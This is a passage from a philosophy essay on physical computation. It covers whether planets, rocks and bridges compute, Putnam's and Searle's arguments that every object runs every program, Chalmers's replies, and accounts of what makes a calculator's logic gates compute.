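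He could demand something stricter, for instance that each cell respond only to a few others. That might exclude the planets, since they all attract one another, but it would include a heated iron bar, whose pieces mostly affect their neighbors. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives a more general reason to doubt that any such demand will succeed. A spin glass is a magnetic material whose particles influence one another and settle into a state of low energy. Physicists used the mathematics of spin glasses to design neural networks, including one that can place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Scientists say that the network computes but not that the magnet does, even though the two have the same pattern of connections and obey the same kind of equation. No condition on architecture can therefore separate them. Shagrir cites Campbell and Yang as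 making a similar point against Copeland.

Dehghani still answers "NO!" when asked whether a rock computes its trajectory or the solar system computes Newton's laws. The planets pass his test about shared labels if the labels are exact positions and velocities, and he allows continuous labels. His answer therefore depends on his further requirement that the labelled states be clearly separate and that the steps between them survive noise. A digital circuit meets this requirement because it pulls a slightly wrong voltage back towards the standard value, whereas nothing pulls a nudged planet back to the middle of its sector. This physical difference is real, but analog computers often let small errors persist too, and Dehghani wants his account to allow for analog computing.

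The dispute is therefore about which mappings to permit, and the same question arises in newer theories of computing. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert, 2025) also defines a system's computation by maps between its evolution and that of an abstract machine.

### Accepting that planets compute

Campbell and Yang recommend keeping the counterfactual account and accepting that planets compute. They see no reason to prefer Copeland's account, which has the same consequence and is more complicated. They also reject Shagrir's requirement that a computing system have representations, because they think it makes a computational theory of mind circular. They reject Piccinini's requirement that the system have a function because they doubt that anyone has a good theory of natural functions.

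Piccinini objects that the counterfactual account cannot distinguish a computational explanation from an ordinary causal one. Campbell and Yang want to explain minds by what brains compute, and they are happy for that to be a kind of causal explanation. They quote Chalmers, who regards the language of computation as a way to describe a system's causal organization without its physical details. Their answer is consistent, but if "the brain computes" means only that the brain has a reliable causal organization, it is no longer an interesting discovery about the brain.

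Another objection is that people ordinarily distinguish things that compute, such as phones and calculators, from things that don't, such as puddles and planets. Campbell and Yang admit that the counterfactual account fails as an analysis of the everyday word. They reply that this is a different task from defining the technical notion that a computational theory of mind needs, which is all they care about.

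But scientists make this distinction too. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, observes that researchers use computer models to study both the solar system and the brain, but take only the brain to be computing. He found that none of the usual tests for computing excludes the planets. Planets follow causal laws regardless of what anyone takes their states to mean, they fit a mathematical description, and they may even carry information, for instance about the Big Bang. He concluded that calling something a computer is partly a matter of perspective. His later example of the magnet and the neural network is harder for Campbell and Yang to set aside as everyday usage, because physicists don't say the magnet computes even when they describe it in exactly the terms they use for the network.

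The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physical computation adds that computer scientists put a great deal of skilled work into building machines that compute reliably. If rocks and hurricanes compute in the same sense, it is unclear what that work achieves. Limited pancomputationalists reply that matter already computes, and the hard part is making it compute something in particular. Shagrir agrees in his 2022 book that this form of pancomputationalism does no serious harm, since a rock may implement a one-state automaton while a laptop implements a far more complex one. He notes that every physical object also has a mass, and nobody concludes from this that mass is not an objective property.

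Saying that planets compute is therefore a defensible choice about how to use the word "compute", but it is a mistake to then draw conclusions about the planets from the word's richer, everyday meaning.

### What follows if they do

Suppose the solar system does compute f, where f is given by the laws of motion. As with the bridge, this would only mean that it obeys those laws. It wouldn't follow that the solar system contains symbols or stored instructions, or that it is nothing more than a computation. A ball of rock and a ball of ice with the same mass can follow the same orbit, so f leaves out what the planets are made of. It also leaves out Jupiter's storms and the colour of Mars.

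The conclusion doesn't depend on the success of computer models. The counterfactual account puts no limit on f, so the solar system would still be computing if deterministic laws of nature sent the planets to positions that no Turing machine could work out. Conversely, a program that draws random numbers can model the decay of radium atoms very well, but a radium atom does not count as computing when it will decay.

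Campbell and Yang say that the solar system computes without thinking or feeling, and that it differs from a brain in what it computes. This distinction depends on which computation a system performs, and the counterfactual account allows too many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that one can model a galaxy or a brain using cells and time steps of different sizes, and that a limited pancomputationalist seems committed to saying that the system performs all the resulting computations at once. The planet that counts to eight as it goes round the Sun also counts to sixteen if one halves the size of the sectors and the time step.

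## Does a rock run every program?

A planet that counts both to eight and to sixteen carries out two simple computations, and both depend on how it moves. Searle and Putnam each argued that a common definition of computing leads to a much stronger claim, unlimited pancomputationalism, on which practically every physical object carries out practically every computation. They didn't endorse this conclusion, but used it to argue that if a rock runs every program under a definition of computing, then nobody can explain the mind by saying that the brain runs one.

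### Searle's wall

In his 1990 address, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle did not describe the pattern that would make a wall run a program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that a typical wall has more than 10^25 atoms, but that one might reasonably ask Searle to show that the right pattern is there. A large number of atoms doesn't guarantee it. Searle himself thought a tighter definition of computing could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between a program's states. He didn't mind, because his main objection was that nothing counts as a symbol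 without an observer.

### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A system is open if outside influences such as light and gravity reach it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states, which have no inner structure, and rules for moving between them.

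Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The example is an automaton with two states and two rules: A leads to B, and B leads to A. If it starts in A and changes state once a minute, it goes through ABABABA in seven minutes.

1. Consider the rock's complete physical state at each instant, down to the last particle. Putnam argues that this state never repeats, because the rock is always receiving radiation and gravitational influences from things that change with time, as a clock does.
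2. Divide the seven minutes into intervals of one minute. Let s1 be the collection of all the complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no complete state repeats, these collections do not overlap.
3. Group the odd-numbered collections together. The rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
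4. Map a to A and b to B.

```
minute from    12:00  12:01  12:02  12:03  12:04  12:05  12:06
collection       s1     s2     s3     s4     s5     s6     s7
group            a      b      a      b      a      b      a
automaton        A      B      A      B      A      B      A
```

The rock has now gone through ABABABA. Grouping s1, s4 and s7 as A, s2 and s5 as B, and s3 and s6 as C makes the sequence ABCABCA instead. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and for a run of any length, as long as there are enough intervals.

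Many people object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a real physical state, since its members have nothing in common. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he doubts there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Sprevak adds that grouping states is not wrong in itself. A laptop's computational states are also groups of physically different states, with electrical signals in different places.

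### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock only happens to go from a to b. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled slightly and might have entered complete states that belong to neither group and so have no letter in the mapping. Putnam argued that the rock's state at one time does determine the next, because someone who knew all the laws of nature could work out the later state from the earlier one. But he assumed that this person also knew in advance everything that would reach the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers replies that the earlier state must bring about the later one without depending on those outside influences.

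He also objects that Putnam ignores states that the automaton never enters. Here are two automata with the states C and D added:

| State | Next state in the first automaton | Next state in the second automaton |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | A | A |
| C | D | A |
| D | C | D |

Both go through ABABABA if they start in A. But they are different machines, because if they started in C, the first would alternate between C and D, and the second would go straight to A. Nothing about the rock gives us reason to say it runs one rather than the other. Putnam's groups for A and B include every state the rock was actually in, so C and D have no physical counterparts. We could assign C to states the rock was never in, such as being red hot, but we would have no reason to expect a red-hot rock to move next into whatever we had picked for D.

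Putnam has therefore matched only a trace, the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one run. The automaton also includes the rules it didn't use on that run, just as a Turing machine's table includes its unused rows. The same objection applies to Searle's wall, as it did to labelling the planets to match a laptop's memory.

Putnam had dismissed the idea that counterfactuals could rescue the notion of implementation, on the ground that they depend on vague judgements about which possible worlds are most like ours. Chalmers answers that his condition needs no such judgements. It requires a transition to be lawful: however the system comes to be in a, it goes on to b. His own definition of implementation, for automata with inputs and outputs, builds this in. Suppose an automaton has the rule that state S with input I leads to state S′ with output O′. A physical system implements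 the automaton if there is a mapping under which the following is true for every such rule:

If the system is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this reliably causes it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′.

More briefly, the system's causal structure has to mirror the formal structure of the computation.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then showed that Putnam could easily meet both objections. The rock needs a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, which is any part that has many possible settings and stays at the one it is put in. Sprevak suggests adding a wristwatch. Chalmers thinks most physical systems already have a clock and a dial. In a rock, radioactive decay might serve as the clock and marks on the rock as the dial.

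Each state of the rock now has two coordinates, the clock state and the dial setting. For the first automaton in the table, the labels are:

```
clock state     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
dial at 1       A  B  A  B  A  B  A
dial at 2       C  D  C  D  C  D  C
```

Suppose the dial is at 1 during the actual run. A passing cloud doesn't stop the clock, so A now leads reliably to B. If someone had set the dial to 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D, as the rules require. The second automaton needs a different second row, CABABAB, and a third row, DDDDDDD. The last column needs a successor too, so Chalmers lets the clock have infinitely many states, which he thinks is realistic for a system that changes continuously.

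Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs. According to Sprevak, philosophers had generally assumed that requiring a system to satisfy the right counterfactuals would defeat arguments like Putnam's. Chalmers had assumed this too, but his repair of Putnam's argument shows that the requirement isn't enough.

He still denies that a rock has a mind, because an automaton without inputs is the wrong kind to produce one. Each of its states can lead to only one other, so the machine has only a few fixed sequences. A wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life could go through a sequence like that, but neither would have done something different if the world had been different, as a person would.

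### The zero box that tests for primes

Inputs make Putnam's task harder. An automaton with two states, Even and Odd, can track whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s by changing state on each 1 and staying in the same state on each 0. A clock and a dial can't implement this automaton, because the clock advances the same way whichever digit comes in.

Putnam accepted that his theorem does not cover every system once inputs and outputs matter, since a rock doesn't take in keystrokes or print text. He argued for the narrower claim that a system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Functionalists think that what goes on inside a system also matters. But if Putnam is right, any system that behaves in the right way has the right inner organization, and functionalism becomes behaviourism.

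Chalmers pointed out that Putnam had again matched only one run, and again he found a way to match the others. This time the system needs an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A tape recorder that never erases anything would do. To track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, one labels the recording 1 as Odd, 11 as Even and 110 as Even. If a 1 comes in after 110, the recording becomes 1101, which is labeled Odd. Different input sequences never produce the same recording, so the labels never conflict.

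An automaton could run a long calculation to test whether a number, up to some limit, is prime, but output zero at every step, whether or not the number is prime. A box that always outputs zero has the same outputs. The box can also be given a dial and a memory that records its inputs. After it receives the number 7 and then nothing for three steps, its memory is in a particular state, and one can map that state to the state the prime tester would be in after the same inputs. If one does the same for every other input history and uses the dial for any states that are left over, all the box's transitions match the prime tester's, including those that don't occur, so the box implements the prime tester.

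Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it, at least for automata of this kind. The recordings have no effect on what the box outputs, but neither does the real prime tester's calculation on its own output, so this is no reason to discount the recordings. And if minds were automata of this kind, any two people disposed to behave in the same way would have the same mind, provided each carried a video camera and a dial.

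### Machines made of parts

Chalmers concluded that the problem was the automaton's states. Each state of a finite-state automaton is just a label, whereas a real computer's state consists of the states of many separate parts. He introduced the combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of values, one for each part. Each part can take a finite number of values, and a rule for each part determines its next value from the current values of all the parts and any inputs. A Turing machine with a limited tape fits this description if one part holds the machine's internal state and each square of the tape has its own part.

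To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part. The mapping must label each region's states separately, and the system's transitions must match the automaton's for every combination of values.

A small example shows why this stops Putnam. Take an automaton with two parts, each of which can be 0 or 1, and let the parts swap values at every step. If it starts at [0, 1], it goes to [1, 0], then back to [0, 1], and so on. Divide the rock into a left half and a right half and label their states as Putnam would:

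```
                12:00  12:01  12:02  12:03
left half         l1     l2     l3     l4
label             0      1      0      1
right half        r1     r2     r3     r4
label             1      0      1      0
```

This matches the actual run. But the left half could have been in l1 while the right half was in r2. That combination is labelled [0, 0], and since swapping two zeros changes nothing, the next state should also be [0, 0]. If each half changes as it did in the actual run, the left half goes to l2 and the right half to r3, which are labelled [1, 1]. Relabelling l2 as 0 would fix the left half here, but it would break the match at 12:01. The halves might influence each other, but probably not in a way that amounts to swapping values.

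The number of possible overall states grows quickly as an automaton gains parts. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) considers an automaton with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values, which gives it 10^1000 possible overall states. Each state must lead to the right next state out of 10^1000, so there are at least 10^1000 constraints. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy them all at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), a number with about 10^1003 digits.

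That is the chance for one mapping, and someone could try a great many. But using more of the rock's physical states to make new mappings doesn't make it easy to find one that works, because each extra state that gets a label must also lead to the right next state. Chalmers admits that he can't rule out that ordinary objects implement every program. Perhaps a rock could if every proton had an infinitely rich inner structure, but he thinks anyone who believes that it does needs a very strong argument.

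Chalmers's definition has a loophole. Suppose each region records the previous states of all the regions, not just its own. Every combination of states then leaves a different record in every region, so we can label the records as we did with the tape recorder. A system with three regions would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps its records would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. No rock grows like this, and Chalmers thinks that even a system that did shouldn't count as an implementation. He accepts that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it. One possibility he mentions is to require that a single uniform mechanism produce each transition.

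### How separate must the parts be?

Sprevak argues that combinatorial-state automata do not solve the problem. Any list of values can be encoded as a single number and recovered from it. The values 3 and 1, for example, become 2^3 × 3^1 = 24, and factorizing 24 recovers them. Every combinatorial-state automaton therefore corresponds to an automaton with simple states and the same transitions, and Chalmers agrees that automata with simple states are too easy to implement. Only the requirement that the parts be physically independent prevents rocks from counting as implementations.

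Chalmers explains independence in terms of separate regions, but Sprevak points out that real computers do not always use them. A device can store two values in the same place at two different frequencies, and a laptop moves data around its memory while a program runs. Chalmers had noticed the problem with memory and left it open.

Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions doesn't rule out rocks. If we divide a rock into regions that touch, each region is an open physical system, so by Putnam's method each can go through the states of any automaton we choose. If we also treat what happens at the borders as inputs and outputs, and label these by Putnam's method, the regions together go through any sequence of lists.

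This is correct for the actual run, as the two halves of the rock show. Sprevak says that extending the argument to transitions that don't occur is "not hard", but he doesn't carry out the extension, which is where Chalmers's system starts to triple in size. So Sprevak has shown that dividing an object into regions adds little by itself and that "independent" needs a better definition, but not that a rock meets Chalmers's whole definition.

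A more recent result does cover transitions that don't occur, but it is about artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues published the same year. If a network already gives the right answers on a task, is large enough, and has layers that lose almost no information, then for any algorithm for that task there is a mapping under which the network implements the algorithm. The match also covers what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the algorithm's variables, and it doesn't require the network to grow.

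The theorem doesn't apply to rocks, because a rock doesn't produce the right outputs. It supports something closer to Putnam's narrower claim that systems with the same behaviour implement the same automata. Chalmers could exclude the theorem's mappings, since they can spread one variable over many units instead of giving it its own region. But excluding them would be awkward for people who study neural networks, because trained networks often seem to spread their variables out in this way.

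Geiger and colleagues accept that the strange mappings are implementations but deny that they explain much. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the answers to those two questions agree. One explanation is that she has a general way of judging sameness. If so, she should also succeed when the experimenter replaces the faces with arrows pointing up or down. This explanation is useful because it predicts new cases, while a mapping fitted to the old cases may describe them perfectly without predicting any new ones.

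### Transitions that never happen

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, the cognitive scientist Mark Bishop (2002) argues against the requirement that unvisited states count. He begins with a machine that Turing described, a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second, unless a brake holds it still. The brake is the input, so the machine's next state depends on both the wheel's position and the brake. But if we know the brake will stay off for the next seven seconds, the wheel can follow only one path, 1231231. Once the inputs are fixed, any automaton's run is a single path like this, which Putnam can match with a rock.

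Bishop then imagines a robot looking at a red square. It runs the kind of program that Chalmers thinks is enough for conscious experience, so we suppose that it vividly experiences red. Now suppose someone deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot doesn't take. The robot still goes through the same states as before, but after enough deletions it can follow only one path, as clockwork does. If this clockwork robot has no experience, then the experience must have changed at some point just because someone deleted an instruction that the robot was never going to use. Bishop doesn't believe this could happen. He concludes that the clockwork robot has the same experience as the original, and that so does any object whose states we can map to the same path.

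In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) present a newer version of the argument, in which rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy would all be conscious if computation could produce experience. They take this absurd result as a reason to deny that it can.

Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot no longer responds to its input. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera has broken, so that the image it stores is always a red square. He argues that this robot should have the same experience as before, because its program is intact and reads the same data as usual, even though the robot no longer responds to what is in front of it. But its program would still respond differently if the stored image were different. Chalmers had already made the same point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, saying that the signals that reach the brain's internal systems should count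 as the inputs.

Bishop's deletions are harder to answer. Chalmers acknowledged that the philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a similar problem in 1989, and said that it needed a detailed treatment of its own. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the other side by arguing that a rock would not respond as a mind does if someone changed its states. That is true, but the deletions call into question whether such unused responses matter to experience.

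Even if Bishop is right about experience, it doesn't follow that a rock runs every program, because deleting unused instructions does change what a machine computes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that getting 3 × 3 = 9 once doesn't make something a multiplier, because a multiplier must also be able to handle the other inputs. A calculator that has lost everything except 3 × 3 therefore no longer multiplies.

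The clockwork robot also differs from the rock. Bishop reduces the difference by using a counter, such as a car's milometer, whose steps are highly reliable. But many parts of the robot's circuits still act on one another while it looks at the square, whereas a milometer has only a few wheels. Someone who thinks experience depends on those interactions can accept all of Bishop's deletions and still deny that the milometer sees red.

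### Who does the work?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers how much computation the mapping requires. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he discusses a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Someone could choose a different starting state of the waterfall for each chess position being considered. The laws of physics take each starting state to a different final state. The person could then label each starting state with its chess position and the resulting final state with a good move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall turns chess positions into good moves.

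But whoever writes the labels must already know the good moves. Aaronson points out that to use the waterfall to play chess, we would need an efficient procedure for turning a position into a starting state and reading a move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is one that plays equally well without it, in about the same time and memory.

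Computer scientists faced a similar difficulty in comparing problems by translating one into another. If the translator is powerful enough to solve the first problem by itself, it can ignore the second, and every problem it can solve "translates" into every other. So they restrict the translator, for example by giving it very little working memory. Aaronson proposes the same rule for the claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a chess program's. Under this rule, the claim has content only if one can show the equivalence by means too weak to solve chess or to simulate the waterfall.

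His conjecture is unproven, and it doesn't contradict Putnam's theorem, which establishes only that a mapping exists, not that anyone could use it. But it gives people who dislike such mappings a good reason to exclude them. How much computing it takes to apply a mapping is a mathematical question, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This test also excludes the zero box, because finding out which state of the prime tester goes with a given recording requires carrying out the prime test oneself.

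### Mappings made after the fact

The same is true of Putnam's rock on a smaller scale. To label s4, someone works out that the automaton is in B during its fourth minute and writes B next to s4. The rock contributes only the fact that s4 differs from the other six collections, so a list of the times from 12:00 to 12:06 would have worked just as well. Someone who studied the finished mapping could learn which automaton its maker had in mind, but the only thing they would learn about the rock is that its state never repeated.

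Unlike Putnam, Arup's engineers decided how to measure the position of the bridge's deck before the crowd arrived, so the deck's movement could prove their model wrong, and it did. Putnam assigns the labels to whatever states the rock turns out to have been in, so nothing the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07 could have proved him wrong. His mapping also makes no predictions. The automaton will be in B during the eighth minute, but nobody can say which physical states of the rock count as B until the rock has entered them.

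Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a stone can implement practically anything. He thinks causal requirements exclude too much. When a person works through a Turing machine's table with pencil and paper, each row of symbols is a stage in a real computation, but no row causes the next. Chalmers could reply that the person is part of the system and would have written different rows if the tape had been different.

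Schweizer holds that describing something as a computer is a convention people adopt when it is useful. The description is of little use for a stone but very useful for a desktop computer, because someone who knows which program is running can predict what a key press will do without knowing anything about the circuits.

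## What makes a pocket calculator compute?

If someone types 53 + 47 into a pocket calculator and presses the equals key, the display shows 100. Nearly everyone agrees that the calculator has computed something, including people who deny that rocks, planets and bridges ever do, but they disagree about what makes this a computation.

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, gives a definition of adding that fits the calculator. A physical system adds if there is a mapping from its states to numbers under which going into the state for n, and then into the state for m, causes it to go into the state for n + m. Kirchhoff, in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, quotes the example from her 2025 book, which uses the same sum:

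```
numbers            53  ,  47   --- plus --->     100
                    ^      ^                      ^
mapping             |      |                      |
physical states    p1  ,  p2   --- causes --->    p3
```

In a calculator, p1, p2 and p3 are patterns of voltage. The same mapping has to work for many other pairs of numbers. Egan adds that a calculator with the right causal organization has the capacity to add, but does not actually add until it receives inputs that one can interpret as numbers.

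A footbridge can also meet this definition. Suppose the span has a stiffness of 400,000 newtons per metre, and every 100 newtons of sideways pull stands for 1. Someone pulls the span with 5,300 newtons (53), and someone else adds 4,700 newtons (47). The span comes to rest 2.5 centimetres to the side. If every quarter of a millimetre stands for 1, this displacement stands for 100, the sum of 53 and 47. The mapping works for any two pulls that are not too strong for the steel.

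If the calculator computes and the bridge does not, the calculator must have something besides a mapping. The difference might be that a company designed it to add, that people read its display, that its states stand for numbers, or that its circuits treat slightly different voltages as the same digit. A puzzle about electronic gates makes it harder to say which of these matters.

### One circuit, two functions

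A calculator's circuits consist largely of gates, small devices that take in one or two voltages and put out another. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate for which 0.2 to 0.7 volts is low and 1.0 to 1.5 volts is high. Its output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually write 0 and 1 instead of low and high, and there are two ways to do so:

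| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If a high voltage means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing about the voltages favours either description, so Fresco and colleagues say it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. The engineer Ralph Slutz had a similar example in about 1950.

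The choice of which voltage means 1 changes the function a circuit computes. If high means 1 and low means 0, a circuit that adds two seven-digit binary numbers and gives an eight-digit result computes n + m, so the voltages for 53 and 47 produce the voltages for 100. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same circuit computes n + m + 1. The two readings of any seven voltages add up to 127, so the voltages that meant 74 and 80 under the first reading mean 53 and 47 under the second. The circuit still turns them into the voltages that meant 154, but those eight voltages now mean 255 − 154, or 101. The result is likewise one more than the sum for every other pair of inputs.

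Some circuits don't have this ambiguity. A NOT gate puts out a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout its truth table leaves the table unchanged. Fresco and colleagues point out that a circuit made entirely of gates with this property has it too.

### Gates with three voltages

One might try to remove the ambiguity by insisting that high always means 1. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes gates for which this isn't enough. In the version in his 2022 book, they distinguish high (7 to 10 volts), medium (4 to 6) and low (0 to 3). Three of them, P, Q and R, behave as follows, whichever input comes first:

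| Inputs | Output of P | Output of Q | Output of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | medium | high |
| high, medium | medium | high | medium |
| high, low | medium | high | low |
| medium, medium | medium | medium | medium |
| medium, low | medium | medium | low |
| low, low | low | low | low |

To describe these gates with only two digits, one has to group medium with either low or high. The result depends on the grouping:

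| Gate | Only high counts as 1 | High and medium count as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | AND | OR |
| Q | exclusive OR | OR |
| R | AND | AND |

Exclusive OR gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. A circuit that adds two binary digits can use an exclusive OR gate for the right-hand digit of the result and an AND gate for the carry. So P and Q together make an adder if only high counts as 1. If medium counts as 1 too, both are OR gates, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 11 instead of 10.

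R is an AND gate whether only high counts as 1 or medium does too. But when both its inputs are medium, it takes 0, 0 to 0 in the first case and 1, 1 to 1 in the second. Shagrir also connects the gates in the order R, P, R, P. This sequence performs four AND operations if only high counts as 1, and AND, OR, AND, OR if medium does too.

These gates are quite unlike Putnam's rock. Each grouping sorts the voltages the same way throughout and covers every possible input, so each satisfies Chalmers's demand that a system's causal structure mirror the computation. There are also few possible groupings. The only other way to sort three voltages into two groups is to put high and low together, which fails for P. Two high inputs give high, but a high and a low give medium, so the same pair of digits would lead to different results. However one labels the groups, P is an AND gate or an OR gate and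 never an exclusive OR gate.

So a device's physical behaviour can be compatible with more than one computation, but not with every computation. Fresco and colleagues also stress that the list of a device's physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute, so nobody may choose it at will. Shagrir doesn't claim that every physical system contains such ambiguities, and he admits that his gates might be expensive and inefficient.

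### Symbols that need a user

Searle had already drawn a stronger conclusion from the freedom to choose labels, that even a shop-bought computer computes only relative to its users. The philosopher Ned Block had described gates that work with 4 and 7 volts, and others that work with cats, mice and cheese. Both can compute the same functions, because all that matters is which states count as 0 and which as 1. Searle contrasts these gates with carburettors. They can be brass or steel, but nobody makes them out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, so Searle infers that being a 0, unlike having mass, is not a physical property.

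He makes a comparison with chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if somebody used them or regarded them that way. On this view, the calculator computes for the people who use it. The bridge doesn't compute, but it could start to if an engineer used it to add forces, even with no change to the steel.

Searle rejects the reply that a calculator really manipulates 0s and 1s even though it doesn't really multiply. He considers a machine that multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. It adds in binary, and its simplest instructions only print or erase digits. He argues that if multiplying is just our description of what happens, so is printing a zero, because the circuits contain voltages and no zeros.

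People explain what a computer does by citing its program. They may say, for example, that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running one text editor rather than another. Searle thinks such explanations rely on the programmer's intentions. But an engineer can find out what an unlabelled chip does by testing it, without knowing anything about its designer.

Searle is right that nothing in the circuit makes high voltage mean 1, but that doesn't leave the rest up to the user. Once someone has decided that high means 1, the circuit determines whether the ordinary gate is AND or OR. Users also don't decide which voltages count as the same digit. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, points out that the parts of a computer that handle digits settle only at voltages that count as digits, and that gates respond the same way to all voltages close to one of these values.

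Searle could accept all of this. He agrees that we can discover a pattern in nature with the same form as a program, but he denies that having the pattern is enough for computing. In the discussion that follows *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Egan asks what more anyone could require, because "We can't somehow force the mathematics into the world." But if the pattern is enough, the bridge that adds forces also computes.

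### Parts that have the function of handling digits

Piccinini tries to rule out the bridge without requiring a user. He defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings of digits from input strings, and possibly from its internal states, according to a general rule. A digit is a physical state, such as a voltage within a certain range, that the mechanism's parts reliably distinguish from other digits. A string is a sequence of digits.

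To add two four-digit binary numbers, for example, a circuit adds the right-hand pair of digits, passes any carry to the next pair, and so on. A carry that arrives too late has no effect on the result, so the parts must be synchronized. The battery and the case also have functions, but they take no part in the computation.

Piccinini later limited this definition to digital computers. In his broader account, a computing system has the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever the system manipulates, such as a voltage. It is medium-independent if the rule depends only on differences between its states, not on what it is made of. A device can follow the rule for AND using voltages, gears or water pressures. A stomach also has a function, but on this account it does not compute, because a rule describing digestion must include the chemistry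 of food.

The calculator passes this test because its circuits' function is to handle digits. The bridge fails because its function is to carry people across the river, which depends heavily on what the bridge is made of. The calculator computes even if nobody reads its display. If a book fell on the keys and happened to press 53 + 47 =, the calculator would still compute the sum.

The ambiguous gates cause some trouble for this account. One response is that 0 and 1 are only names, so the ordinary gate computes the same thing whatever people call its voltages. Fresco and colleagues report that the philosopher Joe Dewhurst takes this approach, identifying what a gate computes by its actual voltages. They object that an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would then compute a different function from one working between 50 and 100 volts, and that an electrical and a hydraulic AND gate would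 never compute the same function. This is awkward if computing is supposed to be independent of the medium.

One can look at the parts next to a three-voltage gate to decide which voltages count as the same digit. If the next component responds to medium voltage as it does to low, the two voltages are the same digit for that mechanism. Shagrir replies in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the ambiguity can extend to the entire system. Others therefore look to the system's environment.

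The account's biggest difficulty is explaining what gives something a function. People give a calculator its function, but a brain would need one that nobody gave it. In his paper, Piccinini stays neutral between theories of function. He says biologists and engineers use evidence to determine functions, as when they say the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a noise.

The choice of a theory of function affects what counts as computing. If a thing's functions come from its history, through design or natural selection, then a calculator that came together by pure chance would have no function and would not compute, even if it gave the right answer to every sum. If functions depend instead on what a part contributes now, the chance calculator might compute, but we would still have to explain what the part contributes to and why that contribution counts.

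### What the voltages represent

A device built from Shagrir's gates carries out several computations at once, but people usually mention only one when they say what it computes, and they may mention a different one in a different setting. Something has to select the computation, and Shagrir argues that what a system's states represent does so, at least partly.

Shagrir's example is an artificial arm with two pressure sensors, on the left and right of its grasping surface. The sensors feed a gate whose output is low only when both inputs are low. In one version, the sensors send a high voltage when something presses on them, and a high output makes the arm move. The arm moves if something touches either side, and we would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other version, pressure produces a low voltage, and a low output makes the arm move. The arm moves only if something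 touches both sides, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes AND. The gate is the same in both versions, and Shagrir says the difference is that a high voltage represents pressure in one and a low voltage does in the other.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, says that causes explain the difference. She thinks that once we know how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives, representation adds nothing to the explanation. Her reply shows that the example doesn't establish Shagrir's conclusion, since the wiring of the sensors and the motor explains both arms' movements. But it also means that we have to look beyond the gate to know whether it is AND or OR. Shagrir's argument that we must look outside the gate is therefore stronger than his argument that what we find there must be content.

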